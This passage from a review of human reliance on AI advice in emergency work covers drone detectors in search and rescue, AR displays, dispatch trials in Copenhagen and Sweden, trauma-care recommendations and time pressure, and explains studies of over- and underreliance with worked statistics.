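NDTV's *Hiker missing for nearly a year found after AI spots his helmet* reports that the software highlighted a series of "suspicious spots" for people to check, rather than giving Ivaldo's location. The number of spots that turned out to be rocks or litter would show how much filtering the rescuers had to do, but the news coverage concentrates on the one that was right. The case also suited software that looks for unusual colours and shapes, because the phone had narrowed the search area and the helmet was red. A hiker in a grey jacket might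 have been much harder to pick out.

A collection of news stories would make AI detectors look better than they are, because successful finds make the news while misses may go unnoticed. If a detector leaves a picture unmarked and nobody opens it, rescuers will learn of the error only if someone later finds the person in the area it shows and goes back to check the picture.

### Why most marks are false

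Suppose a drone takes 10,000 pictures and five of them contain a person. The detector marks 90% of the pictures with a person and wrongly marks 1% of the others. On average, the results are as follows.

| | Person in picture | No person in picture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 4.5 | 99.95 | 104.45 |
| Not marked | 0.5 | 9,895.05 | 9,895.55 |
| **Total** | 5 | 9,995 | 10,000 |

Only about one in 23 of the detector's marks is correct (4.5 of roughly 104). The detector is right about 99% of all pictures, but so many pictures are empty that a 1% error rate on them produces far more marks than the five pictures that show a person could.

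The detector is still very useful. At ten seconds a picture, one reviewer would need almost 28 hours for the full set and about 17 minutes for the marked pictures. A reviewer can quickly dismiss a false mark by zooming in and seeing a rock, but in a collapsed building, a crew may have to dig for hours to check one.

Reviewers can learn to dismiss the AI's marks because almost all of them are false. There is about a 40% chance that the first 20 are all false, and a reviewer who dismissed every mark without looking would be right about 96% of the time but would find nobody. Feedback strengthens the habit, because reviewers who check a false mark soon see that it is something like a rock, but they get no feedback when they dismiss a true one. They can grow steadily more confident in dismissing marks, and may need retraining before they take the marks seriously again.

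The evidence that searchers develop this habit is mostly indirect. Laboratory studies modelled on airport baggage screening have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* (2026), participants played firefighters in a virtual environment, and their expectations about the prevalence of hazards affected their search. But they were looking for hazards, which is a different task from reviewing AI marks. *Camera Angle and Terrain Homogeneity in WiSAR Visual Search* (2026) also identifies a gap in knowledge about how camera angle affects people's performance at searching drone pictures, although wilderness search organisations are using more drones.

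Developers can reduce false marks by making the detector stricter. Suppose a stricter setting wrongly marks only 0.1% of empty pictures but detects only 60% of those with a person. The reviewer sees about 13 marks, three of them correct. Three correct marks are enough if all five pictures with a person show the same hiker, but if they show five different people after a flood, the stricter setting leaves an average of two people unmarked, up from 0.5 at the earlier setting.

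A detector may miss a hiker in several pictures for the same reason, such as a tree or shadow that hides the hiker in all of them. If it misses the hiker in 10% of pictures and its errors are independent, the chance of missing the hiker in all of five pictures is 1 in 100,000. If the errors share a cause, the chance could be far higher.

Wrongly dismissing a mark also misleads the rest of the search. Suppose a search leader thinks there is a 40% chance that a hiker is in a certain valley, and that a flight over it would reveal a hiker there 90% of the time. If the team finds nothing, the chance that the hiker is there falls to (0.4 × 0.1) / (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6), or about 6%, and the leader sensibly moves on. But if reviewers dismiss half of the true marks, the flight would reveal the hiker only 45% of the time. The chance should then fall only to (0.4 × 0.55) / (0.4 × 0.55 + 0.6), or about 27%,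 which might justify another flight. One firefighter in the Swiss drone trial expected crews to stop checking an area once a drone had found nothing there. As the example shows, this could be a serious form of overreliance, even though the software has made no recommendation.

### Search professionals with simulated AI

An experiment with 24 search and rescue specialists examined how teams interpret the marks together. Small teams reviewed video from a search and made group decisions, some with AI support and some without. Virginia Tech's *Rescue Reimagined* (2025) appears to describe the same experiment. The researchers filmed a staged search from the viewpoints of several actors. Participants from search and rescue, police departments and the military would gradually discover that a driver had gone off a bridge into a river.

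The study used a new version of the Wizard-of-Oz method called the Council of Wizards. Each "wizard" is a person playing a separate AI system, with its own view of the scene and its own ratings of how much to trust the other sources. A team can receive advice from what looks like several systems at once, such as a drone, a headset and a camera on a search dog's harness. Virginia Tech describes running the footage through object-detection software, so real detectors may have produced the marks while people controlled how the systems exchanged them.

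The ratings came from a program called PerceptiSync, which Wilchek, Luther and Batarseh (2026), in *From Explainable AI to Human-Centered System Reliability*, explain. It builds on a formula that compares the evidence for a source with all the evidence about it:

reliability = α / (α + β + γ)

Here α is the amount of evidence that confirms the source's reports, β the amount that contradicts them and γ the amount that remains unclear. If a drone has sent six confirmed reports, one contradicted report and three unclear ones, its score is 6 / 10 = 0.6. An unclear report lowers the score as much as a contradicted one. Before the experiment, participants chose how cautiously the program should update its scores, whether it needed past evidence first, and how many reliable observations in a row it required before changing a rating.

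The formula works poorly for rare targets. If a team entered every mark from the 10,000-picture search into it, the detector would score about 0.04, even though it had saved the reviewer more than 27 hours. Searchers need to know how much a mark raises the chance that someone is there, and a team that saw a low score could ignore a detector whose marks raise that chance a great deal.

Teams with AI agreed on a decision in 55.5 seconds on average, compared with 134.3 seconds for teams without it. These figures come from *The Influence of Distributed AI in Trust and Collaboration for Search-and-Rescue Teams*, the consultancy OwnYourAI's summary of a research paper with the same title. The teams without AI talked longer and paused more between steps. They had no shared marks to point at, so each member interpreted the footage individually, and the group became confident only as observations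 accumulated.

There was still disagreement when teams used the AI. Participants said that it helped them notice debris they had overlooked, but some found the marks distracting or had trouble when detections conflicted. According to Wilchek, Luther and Batarseh, some teams used the trust ratings as a common reference point for discussion, while others relied more on personal judgement.

Participants who chose moderate or trusting settings had higher average trust scores and decided faster than those who chose cautious ones. This is weak evidence on whether trust speeds up decisions. The program rated trust under each participant's own settings, so a cautious setting could lower the score regardless of how the participant felt about the AI. People who choose cautious settings may also decide more slowly because they like to talk decisions through.

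The difference in speed is large, but a wrong mark can shorten a discussion as much as a correct one. A mark on a floating car door may save two minutes of argument, while a mark on a floating log may send the boat to the wrong place. Virginia Tech gives no figures but reports that the AI-assisted teams progressed better through the scenario and were better at finding the missing person, which suggests that speed did not ruin their decisions. To measure overreliance, researchers would also need to count how often teams followed wrong marks.

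The 24 participants made decisions in teams, so the effective sample is smaller than 24. With three people in each team, for example, there would be eight teams to compare. Still, the participants knew search work and made group decisions about realistic footage, and few other experiments on AI advice have either feature. They worked online with recorded video, so a wrong decision did not use up daylight or send a diver into the river.

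### Seeing targets through walls

Participants in that experiment received the trust ratings mainly as speech or text. Wilchek, Luther and Batarseh would like to show the ratings in an augmented-reality headset, which adds graphics to the wearer's view, for example as a halo around the display that changes colour with the reliability of the source. The same group has already combined a headset with a search dog. Dogs in collapsed buildings often work out of their handler's sight, and *KHAIT* (Wilchek, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes using object detection and augmented reality to address this. The handler sees video from the dog's viewpoint in the headset and can look for survivors and hazards.

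A headset could make a detection easier to act on, but it can also make bad advice harder to recognise. *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* tested this with 32 people aged 18 to 28 from a university community. They were not rescuers, and the task did not involve finding victims. They stood in a real two-floor building that most had never visited and had 20 seconds to choose which of four coffee machines would give them coffee soonest.

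The best machine depended on the walking distance and the queue. Participants were to assume a walking speed of one metre a second and a wait of 15 seconds for each person in line. A machine 30 metres away with three people waiting would take 30 + 45 = 75 seconds, while one 50 metres away with one person waiting would take 50 + 15 = 65. Everyone wore the same headset and used two displays at different times, each with and without AI suggestions. One was a small flat map, and the other was a see-through view that showed the machines and queues in their real positions behind the walls.

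The study used the simulated AI described earlier, which was 75% accurate on average. The researchers scored participants' choices the same way, counting the choice of a middling machine as half right.

| | Small map | See-through view |
|---|---|---|
| Median score without AI | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Median score with AI | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Overreliance, per eight trials | 0.72 | 1.41 |
| Underreliance, per eight trials | 0.84 | 1.63 |
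| Average time to choose with AI | 12.1 seconds | 13.0 seconds |

People using the map did better than the AI and gained nothing from its advice. Neither right nor wrong suggestions changed their scores significantly. People using the see-through view did worse than they would have done by accepting every suggestion. Their scores rose by 0.20 when the AI was right and fell by 0.16 when it was wrong, compared with the same view without AI.

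The researchers conclude that the see-through view mainly caused overreliance, even though underreliance was slightly more frequent. They compared participants with someone choosing at random, who would overrely 0.75 times in eight trials and underrely 4.25 times. The effect is clearer when each error is measured against the number of chances to make it. Three of the eight suggestions were poor enough to overrely on, and participants accepted about 47% of these with the see-through view and 24% with the map. Participants could underrely in the seven trials where the AI did not suggest the worst machine, and they rejected its suggestion for a worse one about 23% of the time with the see-through view and 12% with the map. The see-through view thus had roughly double the map's rate of both errors, which suggests that it made good and bad suggestions harder to tell apart.

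The researchers counted overreliance in the traditional way, which includes people who already held the wrong opinion. The fall in scores after wrong advice is therefore better evidence that the AI misled people.

Interviews help explain the result. With the map, 22 of the 32 participants usually made their own choice and then checked it against the AI. With the see-through view, they often started from the AI's suggestion. In that view, figures in a queue hid one another, and a machine just behind a wall looked close even when the way round was long. Some people also found the suggestions more convincing because they looked so realistic in the building. Confidence was about the same with both displays, so participants did not notice they were choosing less well.

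A firefighter could experience the same illusion with a person trapped behind a wall, and might choose the victim who looks nearest over one the crew can reach sooner. But firefighters are practiced at finding routes through buildings, and they can sometimes break through a wall. Real smoke, heat and fear might also change how people use either display. The experiment therefore identifies a risk worth testing with crews, but does not estimate how often they would make the mistake.

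The see-through view's one clear advantage was that it helped participants locate the machine. When they pointed to where they thought it was after making their choice, the median error rate was 8% with the map and zero with the see-through view. Good advice is of little use to a crew that chooses the right room but then turns the wrong way. The researchers suggest letting people switch between the displays, so a crew could choose a target on the map and use the see-through view to reach it.

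### AI as a member of the team

Some researchers want AI to do more than mark pictures. *Working in a Heartbeat* (2025) sets out considerations for AI teammates in search and rescue, as part of research on how people and AI can depend on each other's work towards a shared goal. An AI teammate might choose which slope a drone photographs next. People would then have no recommendation to accept or dismiss, so researchers would have to study reliance through other behaviour, such as how often people check the drone's route or take over control.

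Adding a machine to a team can also change how its human members work with one another. In *How do robots impact search-and-rescue teamwork?*, Spencely reports that Ranjana Mehta, an engineer at the University of Wisconsin, studies this by collecting and analysing neural data. Such data may reveal effects that people cannot describe in an interview, but researchers would also need to record decisions to learn whether anyone acted on a robot's information.

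The content and timing of the AI's messages also affect team performance. *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action* reports on AI advisers that sent messages to people in simulated search and rescue teams. Messages helped when they gave objective information to the right person at the right time, but messages meant only to motivate people made the team perform worse. This may help explain why some of the 24 search specialists felt overloaded, because a detection that helps a drone operator decide where to look again may only distract the dog handler.

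## AI advice in emergency calls and casualty care

The evidence on reliance is better in emergency medicine than in firefighting or search, because researchers in Denmark and Sweden have randomly assigned AI advice to real emergency calls. The Danish dispatchers made almost the same decisions with the advice as without it, while the Swedish dispatchers often changed theirs. Evidence on care at the patient's side comes mainly from simulations and interviews.

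### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

A dispatcher who recognises a cardiac arrest over the phone can tell the caller how to give chest compressions before the ambulance arrives. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested whether software could help dispatchers recognise more cardiac arrests. From September 2018 to December 2019, a model processed the words spoken in calls to Copenhagen's emergency medical service and recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. When the probability passed a threshold, the software could display an alert on the dispatcher's main screen. The dispatchers, who were nurses and paramedics, could ignore the alert, but were instructed to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle immediately if they accepted it.

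The model processed 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 were for confirmed cardiac arrests that no ambulance crew had witnessed. It detected more of these arrests than the dispatchers did but also raised many more false alarms.

| | Model | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrests recognised | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Other calls correctly ruled out | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Suspected arrests that were real | 17.8% | 55.8% |

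These accuracy figures are out of date because speech technology has improved greatly since 2019. The dispatchers' behaviour is still worth studying, as hardly anyone has since observed reliance on AI in real emergencies.

Each time the model flagged a call, the researchers randomised whether the dispatcher saw the alert. For the main comparison, they kept only calls in which the model was right, and excluded cases such as those where someone had started chest compressions before calling. This left 654 cardiac arrests. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 (93.1%) with alerts and 304 of 336 (90.5%) without them, a difference that chance could explain. They took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest in both groups, although the model flagged the arrests about 20 seconds sooner.

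Both groups did better than the 77.5% in the table, probably because the comparison left out arrests that the model had missed. Those arrests may also be hard for people to recognise.

Every alert in the comparison was correct, so the trial measured underreliance but not overreliance. Dispatchers failed to recognise 22 arrests even though a correct alert had appeared on their screen. At the error rate of the group not shown alerts, they would have missed about 30, so the alerts may have helped them recognise about eight more arrests. Blomberg and colleagues do not compare how the two groups responded to false alerts, so it is unknown how often an alert led a dispatcher to send a full cardiac arrest response to someone who did not need it.

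If dispatchers had followed every alert, they would have caught 54 more cardiac arrests across the two groups. They would also have sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or about 28 for each additional arrest. That would have raised urgent dispatches by only 2.7%, which may be worthwhile when ambulances are available, but less so when every crew is busy and an unnecessary dispatch delays help for someone else. The trial did not compare survival, so it can't show how many of the 54 people would have lived.

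### Why the alerts changed so little

Dispatchers recognised the arrest 20 seconds after the alert appeared when they could see it, and 22 seconds after it would have appeared when they could not. This small difference suggests that most of them kept asking their own questions until they were convinced.

Blomberg and colleagues think that dispatchers lacked confidence in the model, and write that they should have trained the dispatchers better. They also recommend reducing false alarms, which made up more than four in five alerts. Dispatchers could learn to dismiss alerts that are so often false, as search reviewers can learn to dismiss marks on drone pictures. However, the software displayed only about five alerts a day across the centre, so an individual dispatcher would have seen few of them and may have had too little experience to know how reliable they were.

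The alerts also came without reasons. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) uses the Copenhagen software as its example of a tool that does not explain its predictions. A dispatcher could not tell which of the caller's words had triggered an alert, so could not ask a follow-up question to check it. This is a plausible reason for ignoring an alert, but the trial did not test a version with explanations, and in other experiments explanations have often failed to improve reliance.

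The trial's design may explain part of the gap. The researchers had planned for a difference of 10 percentage points, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of the arrests, so the alerts could have added at most 9.5 points even if dispatchers had followed every correct one. Given the number of calls, the result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 7. The same dispatchers also handled calls with and without alerts. If they learned from the alerts to recognise arrests better, recognition would have improved in both groups, hiding some of the benefit. The trial is therefore good evidence that dispatchers often failed to act on correct alerts, but only weak evidence that the alerts had no effect.

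### Choosing who gets the next ambulance

The Swedish trial gave dispatchers advice about which of several waiting patients should get an ambulance first. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, studied two dispatch centres, in Uppsala and Västmanland, from February 2021 to December 2024. When an ambulance became free and at least two low-priority patients needed it, the dispatcher selected those patients on a screen. In about half of these cases, chosen at random, the software then marked the patient with the highest predicted risk. It predicted risk from details such as age and the type of call, the answers to a nurse's structured questions and the words in staff notes. The dispatcher discussed the choice with the nurses who had assessed the patients, and could send the ambulance to a different patient.

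Ambulance crews measured the patients' vital signs on arrival, without knowing whether the dispatcher had seen any advice. The researchers used these to calculate the National Early Warning Score, a standard measure of how ill a patient is. A choice counted as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest score, or to one of those tied for it. The analysis covered 1,245 choices.

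| How the first patient was chosen | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| At random (estimate) | 55.7% |
| By staff without advice | 62.5% |
| By staff with advice | 68.3% |
| By always following the advice (estimate) | 72.2% |

Staff who saw the advice sent the ambulance to the marked patient in 80.9% of cases. This figure overstates their reliance on the advice, because staff who did not see it chose the same patient in 54.0% of cases. In every 100 choices, staff without the advice would have chosen someone else about 46 times, and the advice changed about 27 of those. Assuming it never turned staff away from a patient they would have picked anyway, they switched in about 58% of disagreements. By a similar calculation, the Copenhagen alerts changed perhaps 8 of 30 missed cardiac arrests, or 27%.

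Staff rejected the advice in roughly 126 of 660 cases. Following it every time would have produced an estimated 26 more correct choices. However, this estimate relies on the early warning score alone to determine who needed help first, and a nurse may have had a good reason to worry about a patient whose vital signs later turned out to be normal.

The software also showed how confident the model was, with a red mark for high confidence and an orange one for low. The marked patient was the right choice in 78.5% of the red cases and 67.4% of the orange ones, so the color was a useful clue about when to rely on the model. Staff made almost no use of it, following the red marks 81.7% of the time and the orange ones 80.3%, a difference that chance could explain.

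This may have done little harm. Spangler and colleagues estimated that staff would have been right 71.8% of the time if they had followed the red marks and used their own judgement for the orange ones, almost the same as if they had followed every mark. A confidence marker would matter more if the model's uncertain advice were clearly worse than the staff's own judgement.

The advice also seems to have shortened discussions. The median time from pressing the button to sending the ambulance was 96 seconds with advice and 202 seconds without it, although the researchers had not planned this comparison.

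The improvement in correct choices is of borderline statistical significance. The researchers had to estimate some missing vital signs with a method that uses random numbers, and changing the starting point for those numbers could make the result significant or not. They also stopped before reaching the planned 1,500 cases because the results had to go into a doctoral thesis. The two groups were uneven, perhaps because dispatchers who got no advice pressed the button again in the hope of getting some. The software caught simple repeats, and the researchers excluded the other cases they found. If dispatchers did press again for this reason, that is stronger evidence that they wanted the advice than a favourable answer in a questionnaire.

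Over the nearly four years of the trial, staff did not clearly become more or less willing to follow the model. The odds that they followed it fell by an estimated 2% a month, which could be chance. If the fall was real, compliance that started at 85% would drop to about 82% after a year and 69% by the end of the trial, so a service that used such a tool permanently would need to keep checking how often staff followed it.

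Several differences between the trials could explain why the Swedish staff relied more on AI. They requested the advice by pressing a button, whereas the Danish alert appeared while staff were talking to a frightened caller. Following the Swedish advice required no extra ambulance, since one was already going to one of the patients. An error also did less harm, because nurses had already judged all the patients to be low priority. Two trials with different software in different countries can't show which of these differences matters most.

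Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, searched for journal articles published between January 2021 and early August 2026 and found 18 relevant studies. Only the Danish and Swedish trials were randomised. They judged one of these trials to have a high risk of bias and had some concerns about the other. Eleven of the 18 studies developed a model and tested it only on past data from the same source. More recent work covers other illnesses. For example, *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues, 2026) describes a retrospective study of an AI model for recognising strokes. Studies of past calls can show whether a model would have been right, but not how dispatchers would have used its advice.

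### Summaries and recommendations in trauma care

Once a patient reaches a medical team, software can organise what the team already knows or recommend a treatment. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared these two kinds of help in an online experiment with 35 surgeons, physicians and other emergency care providers from six US health systems. The participants work in hospitals, so they are not responders in the sense used here, but they take over from ambulance crews and, like responders, have to decide within minutes.

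Each participant heard 12 recorded reports about injured children, based on real cases that had been hard to decide. They had to decide whether each child needed a blood transfusion and whether they needed neurosurgery. The reports lasted 91 seconds on average, and participants had another 30 seconds to finish answering while a clock counted down.

In three cases, participants had no AI support. In another three, a display collected the findings as they came up in the report and highlighted abnormal ones. In the remaining six, the same display added a risk prediction and a recommendation on each treatment when the report ended. The researchers simulated the AI so they could control its errors, and they made nine of its 12 recommendations correct. They warned participants that the system could make mistakes but did not say how often.

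| | No AI | Summary | Summary and recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, if the final answer came during the report | 56% | 55% | 64% |
| Correct, if it came after the report | 55% | 65% | 68% |

Participants were significantly more accurate with both AI summaries and recommendations than with no AI, with 1.8 times the odds of a correct answer. With summaries alone, the improvement over no AI was not significant. The difference between the two kinds of AI support was also not significant, so the experiment does not establish that adding recommendations to summaries improves accuracy.

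The recommendations probably improved accuracy less than the overall result suggests, because participants did better in the cases with recommendations even when they settled on an answer before any recommendation appeared. Of these early answers, 64% were correct, compared with 55% in the summary-only cases, although the display was the same up to that point. Some of the difference could arise because people who later corrected a wrong answer no longer counted as having answered early, and the rest may be due to chance.

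In 134 of 408 decisions, participants answered and moved on to the next case before the AI recommendation appeared. About half of all first answers came after the ambulance report and first vital signs but before the examination findings. This fits the idea that experienced people act on the first pattern they recognise. It also makes it hard for designers to time the advice, because early advice is based on less information and late advice may go unseen.

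The participants who did see the recommendations seldom changed their minds. When their first answer was wrong and the recommendation was correct, they switched in 15 of 66 decisions, a relative AI reliance of 23%. When their first answer was right and the recommendation was wrong, they kept their answer in 29 of 31 decisions, a relative self-reliance of 94%. The dermatologists described earlier scored 10% and 86% on the same measures, so experts in both experiments rejected most of the bad advice but also most of the good advice.

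Wrong recommendations had more influence on people who were still undecided. In 12 decisions, the participant had not yet answered when a wrong recommendation appeared, and in six of these the participant then gave the same wrong answer. Guessing would produce about the same result, and 12 decisions are too few to estimate a rate. Mastrianni and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between cases with right and wrong recommendations. This doesn't show that wrong ones are harmless, because participants saw only 71 of them and had often already chosen an answer.

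### Why providers questioned recommendations more than summaries

Afterwards, 18 participants said they had considered the recommendations and 12 said they had ignored them. Some of those who ignored them thought a yes-or-no answer was too crude for decisions that depend on many factors. A surgeon said they knew how their colleagues had trained, but asked whose judgement the AI had learned from. Others worried that rejecting a recommendation could cause distrust within the team or count against them in court. A surgical resident expected junior doctors to find it especially hard to go against the AI.

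Participants raised far fewer objections to the summaries, which one resident called "pretty objective". They used the summaries to keep track of spoken findings and check their own reasoning. A summary does not openly contradict anyone, so it threatens a doctor's authority less.

This makes a summary's errors harder to notice. A display can highlight a slightly fast pulse without showing that nobody has examined the abdomen yet. The reader may draw the wrong conclusion and believe it is entirely their own. The displays in the experiment left out findings the team had not yet collected, and Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that a future version should show what is missing. They planted errors only in the recommendations, so the experiment did not measure how often a wrong summary would mislead people.

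Doctors may also want different things from AI before and after they use it. While designing the displays, the researchers surveyed 19 physicians at one of the hospitals. Seventeen wanted the system to recommend treatments, and only three wanted to know how its developers had built and tested the model. In the experiment, people said they distrusted the recommendations partly because they lacked that information. The two groups may not have included the same doctors, but the survey was a poor guide to what would later make people ignore the advice.

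### Untrained people and an AI call taker

People without medical training are less able to judge AI advice. In *Human-AI Communication in First Aid Response*, Grace, Son and colleagues (2025) recruited 25 students and staff at a US university, with an average age of 24 and no formal first aid training. Each participant found a mannequin in a cubicle with a deep shoulder wound pumping fake blood. A phone rang, and ChatGPT played a 911 call taker. The researchers had instructed it to keep each reply under 30 words and always ask a question.

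To succeed, participants had to find the wound, cover it with cloth or gauze, press firmly and keep pressing. Evaluators scored the 25 participants from 1 to 5. Twenty scored 2 or less, and all of them had left out at least one essential step.

Participants who failed trusted the AI about as much as those who succeeded, with average trust scores of 18.6 and 18 on a scale from 5 to 25. Most participants found the instructions clear and helpful, including most of those who failed. Nobody gave ChatGPT a command, such as telling it to repeat or clarify a step, and only 11% of participants' turns in the conversation included a question.

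ChatGPT's instructions varied from one session to the next. It told 96% of participants to apply pressure and 92% to use a cloth or gauze, but only 72% to maintain the pressure. It mentioned a tourniquet to 20% and moving the victim's body to 52%, although these steps are wrong for many wounds and can do harm. In one session, a participant reported that the bleeding had not slowed and the victim showed signs of shock. ChatGPT replied that emergency services were on their way, then told her to stay on the line until help arrived and said goodbye in the same message.

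The evidence that this was overreliance is mixed. Participants who failed had received much the same instructions as those who succeeded, and nearly all of them had heard the most important one. Many may have failed because they did not know how hard to press, and ChatGPT could not see the wound to correct them. No one treated the mannequin with a human call taker or without help, so it is unclear whether the AI made the results better or worse. The experiment does show that people could trust the AI's advice, follow it as they understood it, and not know that the treatment was failing.

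The participants were lay people, so their failure rate doesn't show how often paramedics would fail. A paramedic knows what firm pressure feels like and would probably object to being told to move a patient for no reason. The sessions took place in early 2024 with a general-purpose chatbot that current models have far surpassed, and it did the call taker's whole job rather than advising one. The result matters most for services that want AI to talk to callers directly, because a caller might stop pressing without noticing, and a dispatcher who listened in could catch this.

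### What ambulance crews say about AI

For *From 911 to Hospital*, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 US emergency medical clinicians in the summer of 2025. Nine were paramedics and 16 were emergency medical technicians, who have less training. Nineteen mentioned using AI for education, such as inventing practice cases, and six used it for work tasks such as writing reports. Some occasionally consulted a specialised AI tool for medical literature while treating a patient. Most of the clinicians were therefore giving opinions on decision support they had hardly used.

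| Concern | Clinicians who raised it, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate or invented output | 19 |
| More mental load and disrupted attention | 15 |
| No human judgement or feel for the scene | 13 |
| Handling of patient data under privacy law | 13 |
| Loss of professional autonomy | 11 |
| Errors caused by wrong or incomplete data entry | 10 |
| Liability if the advice is wrong | 9 |
| Overreliance and loss of skills | 9 |

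These numbers reflect which worries came to mind, so they don't measure how many clinicians hold each one. A clinician who never mentioned liability might still have agreed that it was a problem. The interviewers also asked what an AI assistant should never do, which invites people to think of dangers.

The clinicians' experience gives good reason to worry about bad data. Nineteen of them described how information becomes distorted as it passes from the caller to the dispatcher to the crew. One had gone to calls for abdominal pain and found a patient in cardiac arrest. AI advice based on the dispatch notes would have started from the same error, and a crew that had learned to distrust the notes might not realise the advice depended on them.

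The clinicians' fear of overreliance is harder to assess. Several expected inexperienced colleagues to rely on AI instead of thinking for themselves. This is plausible, because beginners remember fewer cases to check the advice against. But in the experiments with medical experts, underreliance was more common than overreliance. The interviews can't show whether ambulance crews would behave like those experts or like the students with the mannequin, because nobody interviewed was given right or wrong advice to respond to.

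A German test let rescue crews try a wearable computer but measured only their opinions of it. The device, described in *Quantitative Evaluation of KIRETT Wearable Demonstrator for Rescue Operations* (Nadeem, Zenkert and colleagues, 2024), analyses a patient's condition and recommends treatment. In early 2024, 14 people from the fire station and the Red Cross in Siegen tried its software in pairs for 60 to 90 minutes, working on practice cases with a dummy. They ranged from trainees to staff with more than 11 years' experience.

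All 14 respondents said that bringing AI into the emergency services was important or very important. They filled in the questionnaire before trying the software, and almost all of them had little or no experience of AI, so their answers reflect hope for the technology in general rather than a judgement of this device's advice. The published results do not include how often the device's recommendations were right or how often the crews followed them.

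The participants' comments on the hardware have a firmer basis, because they had worn it. The device consisted of a wrist display and a separate box for the electronics and battery, and 11 of the 14 participants found the box uncomfortable. All 14 considered it very important that the device be easy to clean and disinfect, and most wanted a screen that works with gloves. A paramedic who has to take off a bloody glove to read a recommendation may well decide without it, even if they trust the software.

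## How time pressure and wrong advice change reliance

A commander with ten seconds to decide may accept a forecast without checking it, or may not look at it at all. Time pressure can therefore cause either overreliance or underreliance, depending largely on when the advice arrives and how much effort it takes to use.

### How haste pushes people towards advice or away from it

Suppose a commander arrives at a burning block of flats and a tablet marks the east staircase as safe. With a few minutes to spare, the commander would look at the smoke and form an opinion of both staircases before reading the tablet, and so would notice if its advice was different. A commander in a hurry would read the tablet first and start from its advice. Psychologists call this anchoring, in which people begin with the first figure or opinion they meet and adjust it as they think. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues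 argue in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) that people who are short of time may stop adjusting too soon.

Commanders who are short of time also skip checks, even one that might take only 20 seconds, such as radioing a crew to ask what they can see from the foot of the stairs. Stress narrows attention, so people can miss even evidence in plain view. One ambulance clinician interviewed by Hou and colleagues described getting "tunnel vision" on high-pressure calls and missing things that would come up on a calmer one. A commander absorbed in getting a ladder to a window may not see smoke pouring from the staircase marked as safe.

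Time pressure can also keep people from using the advice at all. Four of the 25 clinicians thought using AI in the field could take too long, especially if they had to check its output against another source. In the Copenhagen trial, dispatchers who got an alert during a call mostly continued with their own questions.

People who read the advice may still follow routine instead. Nine of the clinicians said that stress makes them fall back on their training and protocols. Hou and colleagues compare this with an earlier simulation in which paramedics treated a cardiac patient under high stress. The paramedics still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps but communicated less well and remembered less of the case afterwards. Ship commanders and pilots, like the fire commanders Klein studied, draw on remembered patterns when time is short, according to *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based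 Threats in Sociotechnical Systems* (2025). A commander may therefore give an order before finishing a recommendation that takes ten seconds to read.

### Puzzles against the clock

Swaroop and colleagues tested the effect of seeing advice before answering. In their main experiment, 316 people recruited online spent 20 minutes prescribing medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a set of rules to each alien's symptoms. Some saw the AI's recommendation together with each puzzle, while others had to give an answer before they saw it. Half of the participants had a timer and a recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle. A best answer scored 100%, an acceptable but inferior one 50% and a wrong one nothing. The AI alone scored 70%.

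| | No timer | Timer |
|---|---|---|
| Score without AI | 66% | 51% |
| Score, advice first | 77% | 74% |
| Score, own answer first | 79% | 76% |
| Overreliance, advice first | 41% | 59% |
| Overreliance, own answer first | 36% | 44% |
| Time per puzzle, advice first | 76 seconds | 41 seconds |
| Time per puzzle, own answer first | 79 seconds | 55 seconds |

The timer clearly increased overreliance among people who saw the advice first. The increase was smaller among those who had to answer first, and could be due to chance. This fits the idea that making a first judgement gives some protection against overreliance, although it added 14 seconds per puzzle when the timer was running.

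Overreliance increased, but results did not get much worse. With the timer, scores fell by 15 points for people without AI but only 3 points for those who saw the advice first. This group's own hurried answers would have been poor, so relying on a system that scored 70% was often sensible. The researchers also used the traditional measure of overreliance, so some of the increase may come from people making more mistakes of their own.

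An earlier experiment by the same team gave a less clear result. It switched the timer on and off for the same 159 people, and overreliance on advice shown first rose only from 51% to 56%, a difference that could be due to chance. People who had worked with the timer kept working fast after it was removed. If responders do the same, they could learn to skip checks at urgent calls and keep skipping them at calls where they have time.

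Haduong and Smith also put some of their hotel-review readers under time pressure, in an experiment that tested financial pressure as well. Time pressure lowered both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, meaning that readers made less use of right advice and resisted wrong advice less. The simplest reading is that haste made them worse at telling good advice from bad. Haduong and Smith conclude instead that stressed readers relied on the AI more, but that doesn't explain why they made less use of right advice.

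The effect of time pressure also depends on which part of the decision is shortened. Swaroop and colleagues cite an experiment by Cao and colleagues that separated the time people had to study a problem from the time they had to reconsider after seeing advice. Cutting the study time did not consistently increase reliance, and cutting the time to reconsider usually reduced it. When people have only a few seconds to change an answer, keeping it is easiest. A fire commander who has already given an order is in a similar position when a new forecast contradicts it.

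### Pathologists with ten seconds

The puzzles needed no expertise, so they are weak evidence about how trained experts behave. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, studied 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, a routine task that affects which laboratory tests will work. They first did this alone, then two weeks later judged the same images with estimates from a real AI model. About half of those estimates were highly accurate. In each round, the experts judged half of the images against a ten-second countdown, and the image blurred after 7.5 seconds.

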